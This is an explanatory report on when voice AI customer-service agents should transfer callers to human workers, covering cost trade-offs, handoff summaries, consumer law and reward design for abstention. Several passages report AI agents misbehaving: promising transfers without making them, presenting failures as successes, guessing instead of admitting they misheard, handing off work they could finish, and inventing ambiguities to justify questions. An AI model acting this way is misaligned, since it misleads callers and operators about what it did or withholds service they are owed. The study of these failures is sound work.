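From 1 January 2027, California will give customers of private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue the right to a human agent, on phone calls as well as online chat (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). The business must try to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*). New EU rules will also let shoppers ask for human help instead of a chatbot (Wilson, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

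The California law wouldn't have helped Social Security's callers, because it covers only private businesses. It also depends on the customer asking, and a customer who hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to ask.

### Whose costs count

The company chooses the values of k, h, G and C, but the caller often bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose an agent is 96% sure that a payment is correct, and the company bears only 1 of the 19 units that a wrong payment costs. The company's expected loss is 0.08 if the agent acts and 0.10 if it asks, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would act. When the caller's losses are included, the expected loss from acting is 0.80, eight times the loss from asking.

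Handoffs create the same conflict, because the company pays the worker but the caller waits in the queue. A company that counts only wages will set h too high when workers are free, and its agent will keep asking questions to avoid a transfer. When the queue is long, it may set h too low because it doesn't count the callers' waiting time.

Horvitz and Paek proposed a fuller model that includes costs to both the caller and the company. It counts the caller's time with the software and in the queue, and can give a higher cost to time spent on frustrating errors. For the company, it counts the cost of the software, the receptionist and any caller who hangs up. But the model leaves out calls that the software completes wrongly. That may be acceptable for an office directory, where a misdirected caller can try again, but not for a benefits line, where the caller may act on a wrong answer.

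In the Alibaba results, chats that the AI finished alone were 65% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same issue. But customers rated these chats almost one point lower, so a company that tracked only chat length and repeat contacts could miss that customers were less satisfied.

A fairer calculation would set C to the whole loss from a mistake, whoever bears it, and h to the worker's time plus the caller's wait. Companies have little incentive to calculate this way if customers bear the losses left out. A duty to refund misheard orders and reverse wrong payments would give them one, because the company would then bear the customer's loss.

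## Passing the call to a person

Deciding to hand off helps the caller only if someone picks up and knows what the call is about. The agent has to tell the caller about the transfer, keep them occupied while they wait, send a summary to the worker and keep the line open until the worker takes over. Any of these steps can fail even when the decision was right.

### From trigger to resolution

A transfer starts with a signal that other software can act on. When the Taco Bell agent went quiet after the order for 18,000 waters, nothing in the video showed whether it had given up or crashed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for work that people and AI agents share. Under CHAP, an agent that declines to decide sends an explicit message, so other software can't mistake the refusal for silence or a timeout. A phone system could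 fetch a worker as soon as it receives that message.

The agent then tells the caller what is happening and why: "I don't have an allergen list, so I'm putting you through to a colleague." The common failure is a promised transfer that never happens, because a language model can say this without making the tool call that transfers the caller. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automated checks, includes a test of whether a reply connects the customer with a person. A transfer, a support ticket or a statement that someone will be in touch passes, while a phone number for the customer to ring is rightly excluded. The test covers only the agent's words, so "someone will contact you" passes even if nobody does. The phone system's record of a worker answering is better evidence that the caller reached a person.

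While the caller waits, the agent has to show that the line is still open and keep track of what the caller wants. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex agent that passes long jobs to other models and keeps talking in the meantime. The paper lists failures that could also happen while a caller waits for a person: no word on progress, repeated handoffs, a lost question, and a failure presented as a success. In one example, a user asks for a Snake game and then changes the request to Tetris. The system keeps a record of which task is current, so it discards the Snake game when it arrives. Similarly, if a caller on hold says "actually, make it twenty wings", the agent has to update the request, or the worker will answer the old one.

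In CHAP, the person receiving a handoff has to accept it. Without that step, an agent can dial a number and leave the call while the phone is still ringing. The agent should stay responsible for the call until a worker speaks, and return to offer the caller another option if nobody does.

Once the worker is talking, the agent should stop speaking and lose its access to the order system. If it stays on the line to take notes, it can hear both people and could treat the worker's "so, fifty?" as an instruction. The worker also has to check what the agent has already done. If the agent entered fifty wings before the transfer, someone still has to change the order.

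### What the summary should hold

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends that an agent send a person five things: the user's goal word for word, the progress so far, the reason for escalating and the evidence for it, the state needed to resume, and next steps labelled as suggestions. CHAP's handoff message covers the status, the next action and anything blocking it. Both are general designs. A voice agent may also have misheard the request, so its summary needs to separate what the caller confirmed from what the agent heard but did not confirm.

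Suppose a customer phones a restaurant to order wings and a cola, and asks about sesame. A useful summary could look like this:

| Part | Example | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own words | "Can I get fifteen wings and a cola? Is there sesame in them?" (transcript, with the recording attached) | The worker answers a paraphrase |
| Confirmed | One cola; phone number read back digit by digit | The caller has to repeat everything |
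| Uncertain | 15 or 50 wings; asked once, answer unclear | The worker takes a guess as fact |
| Actions already taken | 50 wings entered, nothing sent to the kitchen | The worker repeats an action or misses a wrong one |
| Reason for transfer | No allergen list | The worker fixes the quantity and forgets the sesame |

The recording matters because a transcript contains only the recogniser's version of the caller's words. If the recogniser wrote "fifty" by mistake, quoting the transcript word for word makes the mistake look more reliable. The worker can check the number by listening to two seconds of audio or asking, "How many wings would you like?" An open question is safer than "Fifty wings, is that right?", which the caller could mishear.

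A summary can also describe things the caller never heard, as the log of the stray "ok" call in the freight test did. The software should therefore build the summary from the audio it actually played.

A transcript of the entire conversation avoids some of these errors but takes time to read. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-minute call produces about 750 words, which a worker would need roughly three minutes to read. The table's examples take a few seconds. Workers could have both, with the summary first and doubtful words in paler type, as on the screens Skantze's guides used.

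According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables to the human worker, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history when it escalates an email. The paper notes that none of these examples shows whether the worker understood the material.

No published experiment appears to compare transfers with and without context. A good summary plausibly saves time, but a bad one could be worse than none. A worker who reads a mistaken "50 wings" may never ask about it, while a worker with no summary has to ask what the caller wants and will probably hear the right number. A fair experiment would therefore give one group of workers summaries that contain mistakes.

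### A banking agent that waits for the caller to ask

*Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (Dhagat, Dabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. The agent, presented that June, gives balances and recent transactions and activates or blocks cards. It is a cascade built on Google's Dialogflow CX, and the phone company Twilio connects the calls.

The transfer begins when the agent recognises a request such as "I want to talk to customer care" or "connect me to a representative". Dialogflow returns control of the call to Twilio along with some data, and Twilio rings a fixed customer care number, though a bank could use a queue instead. Twilio can also send the caller to a person or to voicemail if the connection to the agent fails. A language model summarises the conversation for compliance and later review, but only after the call, so the worker who picks up can't use the summary.

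The paper's abstract also says the agent hands complex requests and those outside its scope to a human. But when testers asked for an unavailable service, such as a new loan, the agent directed them to the services it did offer. The body of the paper says the system needs human support only when the customer explicitly asks for it.

Several kinds of confused conversation would get past this design:

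| What goes wrong | What the caller gets |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands and the caller doesn't notice | A wrong answer, with no transfer |
| The agent keeps failing to understand, and the caller doesn't think to ask for a person | More attempts, until the caller hangs up |
| The agent mishears the request for a person | No transfer until a later request succeeds |
| The caller needs a service that the agent lacks | A list of other services |
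| The agent mishears a spoken PIN | Probably the end of the call |

The last row is an inference from tests in which the agent ended the call when testers deliberately entered wrong PINs. Callers can speak their PIN or key it in, and the software would presumably treat a misheard PIN as a wrong one.

The case in the third row could be common. The agent correctly identified the caller's intent in 70% of ordinary banking requests. If it does no better with requests for a person, it will misunderstand 30% of callers on the first try and 9% twice in a row. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it understates the chance of a second failure for a caller whose accent caused the first. Dhagat and colleagues report that users completed 90% of their tasks, but not how often a transfer worked.

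An agent can instead start the transfer itself. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitor, a second program that watches the agent and calls a person if the agent repeats the same action, takes too long or faces a task that is too complex. The monitor passes on the history, the original request, any partial results and the reason for stopping. This design would catch some of the conversations in the second row, but there is almost no evidence in Xu's test that the handoffs work. The success rate rose from 76% to 84% with the monitor, but it made only three handoffs in 517 runs and one of them succeeded, so handoffs can't explain the 44 extra successes. The monitored runs also averaged about 0.0001 seconds, far too short for a person to have taken part.

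### Who takes the call

The steps change with the person at the other end, and so does the most likely failure.

| Receiver | Caller's wait | What the receiver knows | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker listening throughout | Almost none | What was said | The worker's attention drifts |
| A worker called in | The queue | Whatever the summary holds | The caller has to start again |
| A callback | Hours or longer | A summary that may be out of date | Nobody calls, or the caller misses it |
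| No person available | No end in sight | Nothing | The agent promises help or starts guessing |

A worker who has listened from the beginning needs no summary and can catch mistakes the agent hasn't noticed. This works at a drive-thru, where the worker already wears a headset. It is expensive on a phone line, because one person can follow several typed chats at once but can't listen closely to several calls. A phone worker monitoring three calls would have to read transcripts, which removes the main advantage of having a listener.

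CHAP includes a less demanding option called a whisper. The agent asks a person one narrow question, with a deadline and a default answer if nobody responds, and then carries on with the task. A worker could listen to the clip of "fifteen" and answer by pressing a button, without joining the call. The default has to be safe, so the agent should hold the order if no answer arrives. The draft's examples involve choices such as whether to refund or replace an item, and it is unclear whether workers could answer fast enough for a live call.

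When a worker will call back later, the agent should read the caller's number back digit by digit, give a time for the call and a reference number, and say what will happen to the request until then. For example, telling a caller "We haven't placed your order yet" keeps them from waiting for food that hasn't been ordered. The worker who calls back should start by asking whether anything has changed.

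When nobody is available, the agent has to say so plainly. It can save the summary and suggest another way to get help, but a company shouldn't count that as a handoff. The failures at Social Security showed that callers can do everything right and still not reach anyone.

### The worker's side

Supervisors don't catch everything, even with help. In Wang and colleagues' Taobao experiment, workers started 1,362 of the 7,195 takeovers (19%) before any alert, and the monitoring program prompted the rest. The workers weren't necessarily inattentive, since many technical alerts came early in the chat, before a person would have had much reason to act, and workers were handling about three chats at a time.

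The experiment doesn't show how well people monitor an agent that rarely needs them, since a worker took over in 65% of the AI's chats. If only one call in 50 needs help, workers could easily stop listening closely. Alerts reduce the burden but miss the confident mistakes that a human listener is most useful for catching. A company could test its workers' attention by mixing recorded failures into the calls they monitor and counting how many they catch.

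Pay may also matter. Taobao's workers received the same amount for an AI-eligible chat whether the AI or a person finished it, so they had little financial reason to step in early or spend a long time on a difficult case. The drop in effort after frustration alerts was small, though. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical alert, and showed no less empathy, as rated by a language model.

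A company can assign supervision of the AI to a specialised team or mix it with ordinary work. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice trouble sooner, but warn that they would face one frustrated customer after another and gradually lose touch with routine problems. Their experiment did not test these predictions, because it had no specialised team and lasted only 17 days. It did find that when workers supervised the AI alongside their own chats, customers rated those other chats 0.09 points higher out of 5, the chats were 1.8% shorter, and workers switched away from them less often. The gains in rating and length are small, and ratings for the chats eligible for AI fell by 0.41 points.

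Earlier research that the paper cites suggests that receiving the hard cases is a burden for workers. One study found that customers' negative emotions add to a worker's load. A field experiment in a call centre found that a voice agent's recognition failures increased demand for human service.

Companies can underestimate this load if they count calls instead of minutes. Suppose 70 of every 100 calls are easy and take a worker three minutes each, while the other 30 take ten minutes. If a voice agent handles all the easy ones, workers receive 70% fewer calls, but their total time on the phone falls only 41%, from 510 minutes to 300. Their average call nearly doubles in length, with no easy ones in between. A company that cut 70% of its staff to match the drop in calls would leave callers waiting for transfers.

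### What the law requires in late 2026

Spain, the European Union and the US Congress have all addressed access to a person. Spain has a customer service law, Ley 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services sold at a distance. The US Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is still a bill.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Transfer if the caller asks | Transfer if the agent is confused and the caller hasn't asked |
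|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | In force, but companies are still within the period for adapting | Required at any point in the call | No explicit duty |
| EU directive | Applies through national laws since June 2026 | Required before a contract and, in justified cases, after it | No duty |
| US bill | In committee | Would be required immediately | No duty |

Spain's law goes into the most detail. It bans answering machines and similar systems as the only form of customer service, and callers must be able to request a person at any moment. Companies must ensure that 95% of these requests reach someone within three minutes on average. They can't cut a caller off because the wait is long, and they must prove that they comply. The law covers basic services such as energy, water and transport, as well as large companies and central government. According to Palá Laguna (2026), a professor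 of commercial law, financial firms follow their own sector's rules first, and the law was already in force in January 2026. Companies have twelve months to adapt, until around the end of December 2026, although the law's preamble says six.

Article 10 might help a caller whom the agent can't understand. Under it, a company hasn't effectively answered a call if the caller can't explain the reason for it and ask for an operator. A patient who can't make herself understood in four calls could argue that the company never effectively answered. That is only a possible reading, and the article doesn't require an agent to transfer a call when it is unsure.

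The EU directive gives consumers a right to request and obtain human intervention when a financial firm uses online tools. It is aimed at people who need an explanation before they sign a contract. A chatbot on a bank's website clearly fits, but a voice agent on an ordinary phone line may not count as an online tool. *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (LexisNexis, June 2025) reported that, outside financial services, EU consumers had no general right to insist on a person. The newer EU rules for shoppers would narrow that gap.

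The US bill would require a business to disclose at the start of a call that it is using AI, and to tell callers that they can ask for a person located in the United States, if possible by saying a word such as "agent". When a caller asks, the business would have to transfer them immediately, though the bill sets no maximum wait. These duties would begin a year after enactment and apply only to for-profit businesses, so they wouldn't cover Social Security. In June 2026, the tracker page wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the July 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. The companion bill, the U.S. House's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), went to four committees. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

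All three texts leave it to the caller to ask for a person. A law could instead require a transfer after the second failed attempt, which would have helped Emma's callers. An inspector could check this from call records without the agent's confidence scores, although the records wouldn't show a misunderstanding that neither side noticed.

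## Training a voice agent to hand off at the right time

The agent has to learn when it is likely to be wrong so that it can catch misunderstandings that fixed transfer rules would miss. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach this. The agent attempts many practice calls, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how many points a handoff earns.

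### What a handoff should earn

Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, an error loses c points and a handoff earns r points. An agent whose chance of success is p earns p − (1 − p)c on average by attempting the task. Attempting is better than handing off only when

p > (r + c)/(1 + c)

| Penalty for an error (c) | Reward for a handoff (r) | The agent should attempt the task if its chance of success is above |
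|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% (always) |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 19 | 0.6 | 98% |

The last two rows use the costs from the earlier burger and payment examples, with a handoff costing 0.4.

The first row shows how rewarding only completed tasks teaches false confidence. A handoff gets no more reward than an error, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success has a higher expected reward than fetching a person. Rewarding containment is worse because a wrong order that the customer doesn't notice gets the same reward as a right one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that four widely used tests of language models, including the mathematics set GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. A model trained on GSM8K answers therefore gets zero for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong number.

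Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose an agent tries a hard call four times, with one success that scores 1, two errors and one handoff. If c and r are both 0, the errors and the handoff all score 0 and the average is 0.25, so training makes the handoff less likely, just like the errors. If c is 3 and r is still 0, each error scores −3 and the average is −1.25. The handoff's score of 0 is now above average, so training makes handoffs more likely.

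*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies this idea to text models by penalising wrong answers and scoring abstentions as zero. It compares the resulting model with one trained to state its confidence, which abstains when that confidence falls below the threshold implied by the penalty. If stated confidence were accurate, it would suit a call centre better, because the company could change the threshold as the queue grew, whereas a model trained with one fixed penalty has its threshold built in.

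### Instructions and examples

The easiest method is to put instructions in the prompt. This involves no training, so it can only bring out abilities the model already has. By default, the text models that Baan and colleagues tested asked for clarification or abstained on just 3% of questions. Instructions that listed these options made the models use them more often, but their choices still didn't track how much their own sampled answers disagreed. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) found that models that take in audio also tend to answer when they should abstain, although explicit prompting and reasoning recovered much of the missing ability.

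Supervised training adjusts the model to reproduce example conversations that contain a good clarification or transfer. It can teach an agent what to say and when a typical call needs a person. But someone else chose where the handoffs belong, so they may not match the agent's own limits. An example can show a transfer after an unclear address that the agent would have understood, or the agent might fail on a different call that looks easy in the examples.

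### Abstain-R1

Reinforcement learning can use the model's own attempts instead. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B, to say "I don't know" and explain what information was missing. They began with supervised training on 4,600 examples written by a larger model. They then used GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of the questions had no answer. The scores were:

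- On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1.
- On an unanswerable question, any answer earned 0. "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing.

A correctly formatted response also earned 1 point, and a second small model checked the explanations against reference versions. The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions:

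| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Unanswerable: said "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained what was missing | Answerable: right answer | Answerable: wrongly said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| Supervised training only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Supervised training on a larger set | 78.4% | 63.6% | 47.1% | 24.1% |
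| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for a needless "I don't know" | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

Abstain-R1 abstained on unanswerable questions more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that abstained on 52.2% of them. But DeepSeek-R1 got many more of the answerable questions right (78.6%). Liang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves the ability to answer, which is true compared with the original model. However, the version trained without unanswerable questions got ten percentage points more of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy on those questions.

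The gain may also be smaller on unfamiliar questions. On Abstain-Test, which draws on the same sources as the training data, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose by 59 points. On two tests from outside the training data, it rose by 10 points (Abstain-QA, from 30.0% to 40.1%) and 9 points (SelfAware, from 82.3% to 91.4%).

A voice agent would need a different scoring rule from Abstain-R1's. On an answerable question, Abstain-R1 loses a point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer, so guessing scores better even with a 1% chance of being right. The model learns to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as whether a restaurant's wings contain sesame when there is no allergen list. A muffled "fifteen" is different because the caller knows the answer. Under these scores, an agent that recognised this would score better by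 guessing "fifty" than by admitting it hadn't heard.

Other rewards make more use of the model's own uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that a moderate one reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) samples several answers and rewards the model for keeping an answer when most of them agree and discarding it when they don't. Agreement between samples could fail as a signal on speech, as sampling did in Nesterenko and colleagues' test of Qwen2-Audio.

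### Reaching the decision sooner

A voice agent also has to decide quickly, but models trained to reason at length can spend longer on questions they should decline. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that such models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that information was missing, yet often kept reasoning afterwards. In the team's comparison study, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

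The team trained four text models with a reward called SURE:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here, a is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to identify the missing information. A model that first identifies it in sentence 10 and then rightly abstains scores 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it continues to 40.

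SURE shortened reasoning by 44% on average, from 1,261 tokens to 591 on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones. Accuracy on answerable questions dropped by three percentage points, compared with nine for a reward that only penalised length. The paper reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7% in its abstract but 17.5 percentage points in its results section, without explaining the difference. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, so SURE's clearest advantage is speed.

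That is still too slow for a phone call. At 100 tokens a second, a model would need about six seconds to produce 591 tokens, longer than the four-second limit used in the freight test. The agent would have to decide with much less reasoning.

### Training on speech

Abstain-R1 and SURE were both trained on text, where a question can't be misheard. Few studies use speech to train agents to hold back when they should, and none of the three described here rewards the agent for transferring to a person.

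*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ordinary service call. Two copies of the speech language model Qwen3-Omni talk to each other aloud. One plays the caller and stays fixed, while the other learns to look up records and change bookings. An attempt scores 1 if it meets every condition of the task, such as leaving the database in the right state, and 0 otherwise. At first the agent learned little, because GRPO learns from score differences within a group, and in 84% of groups all four attempts scored the same. The team therefore added 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one, which left only 0.4% of groups with identical scores.

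They then tested the agent on τ-Voice, which uses other synthetic voices over simulated telephone audio:

| Share of τ-Voice tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 24% | 53% |
| Agent made a change it shouldn't have | 23% | 10% |
| Agent got stuck repeating a failed step | 14% | 5% |
| Agent recovered after mishearing | 42% | 62% |

The agent also began asking callers to spell their names, although the reward did not cover spelling. A misheard name makes a database lookup fail, so asking for the spelling led to higher scores. The pressure to confirm would be weaker for the wings order, because "fifty wings" is a valid request. The wrong tool call would succeed and earn 0.1, and only the check at the end would count against it.

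The bonuses for successful lookups could even discourage handoffs, because an agent that hands off early gives up the chance to earn them. Ten successful lookups earn almost as much as completing the task. Fan and colleagues write that responsible deployment needs reliable escalation to a human, but their training doesn't address it.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) rewards an agent for declining a request when that is the right outcome. Each practice task that involves a change or tests the agent's limits has one of three correct endings. The agent makes the requested change, refuses because a rule forbids it, or truthfully says that it lacks the ability. The scoring software checks the database as well as the conversation, so a polite reply can't make up for an unauthorised change. A transfer to a human could be added as a fourth ending, scored by whether the call needed one.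 The new model completed 82.0% of tasks in an adapted version of τ-Voice, up from 78.4% for its predecessor, but the comparison doesn't show how much this part of the training contributed.

*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni to choose between staying silent, calling a tool and answering. The training used mainly supervised examples, followed by an exploratory round of GRPO. Latif and colleagues report that the supervised model stayed silent for 91.3% of commands from the wrong speaker but chose the right tool for every command from the nearby user. Speech training can therefore teach an agent when not to act, but none of these studies included a human to hand off to.

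### Classifiers and learning to defer

A company can instead leave the voice agent unchanged and train a separate classifier on past calls labeled by whether they went wrong. The AT&T predictor and the VoiceDialer models worked this way, and a probe does something similar with a frozen model's hidden states. A separate classifier is easier to retrain than the agent itself and works with a rented model, provided the company has enough calls with known outcomes. Latif and colleagues note that such records are scarce and sensitive. They suggest starting with rules written by experts, but these also need data for tuning. In their simulation, hand-written rules led to a wrong action in 5.4% of cases before tuning and 1.1% after.

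A classifier of this kind predicts only whether the agent will fail. Learning to defer adds a prediction of whether the person will succeed. Let m be the chance that a worker gets the request right and h the cost of the handoff. Handing off is then worth m − (1 − m)c − h, and it beats letting the agent continue when

m − p > h/(1 + c)

With c = 3 and h = 0.4, a transfer is worthwhile only if the worker is at least ten percentage points more likely than the agent to succeed. If the agent has a 60% chance of resolving a disputed refund and a worker has a 95% chance, the agent should transfer the call. But if the agent's chance is 60% because the line is terrible, a worker on the same line might have only a 65% chance, and the agent would do better to arrange a callback on another line. A classifier that estimated only p, the agent's chance of success, would treat both calls alike.

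The training data must therefore include how well workers did on calls like these. A model trained as if workers always succeed will send them calls they can't fix. This data is hard to collect because workers' success varies with experience, workload and the quality of the agent's summary. The Taobao experiment suggested that timing can matter too, since workers there took over after customers were already frustrated.

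### What call logs leave out

Any method that learns from call logs has incomplete data, because the log of a transferred call records what the worker did next but not whether the agent would have succeeded without help. Suppose an agent transfers 30 of 100 calls and gets 63 of the other 70 right. If it had kept all 100, it could have got anywhere from 63 to 93 right.

Labelling every transfer as an agent failure ignores the possibility that the agent might have completed some of those calls. A classifier trained on those labels learns to copy the old transfer rule, including its unneeded handoffs. Training only on calls the agent finished understates the risk of failure, because the old rule had already removed the calls it classed as unsafe. Some finished calls can also be wrongly recorded as successes, since a customer may discover a mistaken order only after hanging up.

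The most direct way to estimate how many transfers are unneeded is a random holdout, in which the company picks a small random share of the calls the agent was about to transfer and lets the agent continue while a worker listens. If it does this with 50 of 1,000 such calls and the agent resolves 20 correctly, about 40% of the transfers were probably unneeded, though with so few calls the true figure could be from 26% to 54%. The worker should step in only to prevent harm, or the result will mostly reflect how patient the worker was. A company should never run this test on emergencies, large payments or callers who have asked for a person. To find missed handoffs, it can phone a random sample of customers whose calls the agent finished and check that they got what they wanted.

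Engineers can replay a recorded call to test the agent without putting a caller at risk. They restart the call just before the transfer, connect the agent to a copy of the order system and see what the agent does next. The recording can't supply the caller's answer to a new question, so a simulated caller has to continue the conversation. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* uses a similar method in its practice tasks, where the software saves the conversation and database at an important point and then tries several continuations. Engineers could use replay to compare a handoff with another question from the same starting point, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated caller is. A simulated caller that always answers clearly will make the agent look more capable than it is.

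Human review can cover calls that are too risky for a holdout. *SCOPE* evaluates separately whether the conversation warranted a transfer and whether the agent's last reply made one. The agent passes if the two match, so it can fail by making an unnecessary transfer or by missing a necessary one. Reviewers need the audio as well as the transcript. They should stop listening at the moment of the decision, because knowing that the call ended badly makes a transfer look more obviously necessary. Their labels are still opinions about what the agent could have done, but a company can compare them with the results of a few holdouts to see how far to trust them.

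### How training goes wrong

An agent can easily learn to transfer every hard call. In Abstain-R1, without the penalty for a needless "I don't know", the model gave that answer to 36% of the answerable questions. With GRPO, an agent may also get stuck in the habit. If it hands off in all four attempts at a certain kind of call, every attempt earns the same r, so it has no difference to learn from and never discovers that it could have completed some of those calls. Training therefore has to make the agent attempt some hard practice calls, where a mistake harms nobody.

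*SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a text model for when and what it asks, with another model judging the questions. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than the untrained model's. But a reward for good questions can also teach an agent to ask when it already has the answer, unless each question carries a penalty.

Models can also invent reasons to ask. When Baan and colleagues showed models their own conflicting answers, some models explained the conflict with an ambiguity that didn't exist, such as film adaptations that nobody had made. Depending on the model, between 55% and 64% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous. Since 58.5% of all the questions were ambiguous, the models did little better than picking at random. Baan and colleagues suggest using their method to generate training examples, but unfiltered examples would teach a model to ask the same needless questions.

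*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* limits a similar excess in web searches. If a judge estimates that one search is enough and the model proposes three, the model gets only a third of the reward for the quality of its searches. The average number of searches fell from 4.37 to 1.05 between versions, although the model became slightly worse at deciding whether to search. Training could reduce a voice agent's reward in the same way for each unnecessary question.

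Training can also teach an agent to rely on cues that don't hold on real calls. In the recordings used for *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, the wrong speaker also sounded farther away, so a model could score well by ignoring distant voices. On a phone line, such a model would ignore callers who need speakerphone, like the stroke patient whom Emma asked to stop using it. As a control, the study replaced 1,212 of its 5,748 training examples with a more balanced set, which included distant authorised speakers whose requests the model should carry out.

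Latif and colleagues found a related problem with a detector trained on smart-glasses recordings. On other recordings from the same collection, the detector cut the share of side talk that the agent acted on from 7.9% to 6.2%. But on the recordings with switched speakers, the agent correctly stayed silent 58.4% of the time with the detector, compared with 65.8% when it used its own estimate. Averaging the detector's estimate with the agent's worked better than either one alone on both sets.

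Synthetic voices are also a cue of this kind, since a cascade that abstained well with a synthetic voice did much worse with human readers. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* warns that training on synthetic speech doesn't show how a model will handle real recordings, and the telephone test of SpeechGym's agent still used synthetic callers. Adding traffic noise to the training calls helps only if the noise doesn't reveal the right decision. If every noisy call in training ends in a transfer, the agent will learn to transfer people who phone from a busy street, even when it has heard every word. The training set also needs noisy calls the agent should finish and quiet ones it should hand off.

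## Measuring whether handoffs are calibrated

After training an agent, a company has to find out whether it hands off the right calls. The containment rate can't show this, and it can be higher for the worse of two agents. Suppose two agents each receive the same 1,000 calls, of which 200 need a person. Agent A transfers 100 calls, 80 of which need a person. Agent B transfers 250, of which 180 do. Each missed handoff carries a penalty of 10, and each unneeded one a penalty of 1.

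| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 90% | 75% |
| Missed handoffs | 120 | 20 |
| Unneeded handoffs | 20 | 70 |
| Missed handoff rate (out of the 200 calls that needed a person) | 60% | 10% |
| Unneeded handoff rate (out of the 800 that didn't) | 2.5% | 8.75% |
| Share of kept calls that went wrong | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| Total cost | 1,220 | 270 |

Agent A has the better containment rate but costs more than four times as much. Even transferring all 1,000 calls would cost only 800, if the company had enough staff to answer them. A would have the lower total cost only if a missed handoff cost less than half as much as an unneeded one.

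A containment target can also make missed handoffs unavoidable. If 200 of 1,000 calls need a person, an agent that has to keep 90% of the calls can transfer only 100, so it will miss at least 100 necessary handoffs, however well it chooses which calls to transfer.

The share of correct decisions is only a slightly better measure, because an agent that never transfers anyone would still score 80%, compared with 86% for A and 91% for B. A company should therefore report the rates of missed and unneeded transfers separately.

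Both rates depend on what counts as needing a person. A workable definition covers calls the agent would get wrong, calls in which the caller asks for a person, and emergencies. The company can't identify the first group from the call log, so it needs random follow-up checks and holdouts, both of which require many calls. Checking 300 of the 750 calls that B kept would turn up only about eight missed handoffs, too few for a precise rate.

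### Confidence, timing and different callers

The table shows each agent at only one handoff threshold. To compare other thresholds, the company can rank calls by the agent's confidence and plot the error rate among kept calls against the share of calls kept. The curve shows how well an agent chooses which calls to transfer, separately from how many it transfers. If an agent keeps 90% of calls, even a perfect ranking would leave errors in 11.1% of them, so A's 13.3% is close to the best possible. A chooses its transfers well but makes far too few, and handing off more readily might fix most of the problem without retraining.

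Calibration error measures whether the confidence scores mean what they appear to mean. The usual method sorts calls into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of calls in group b, and N is the total. An agent that would get 800 of 1,000 calls right might look like this:

| Agent's confidence | Calls | Would get right | Gap |
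|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 91% | 4 points |
| 80% | 300 | 74% | 6 points |
| 50% | 100 | 32% | 18 points |

The calibration error averages 6 points, but it is three times as large among the least certain calls, where the agent most often has to decide whether to hand off. The company should report the error near its handoff threshold as well as the average. It also needs to know how the agent would have done on calls it normally transfers, and measuring that again requires a holdout.

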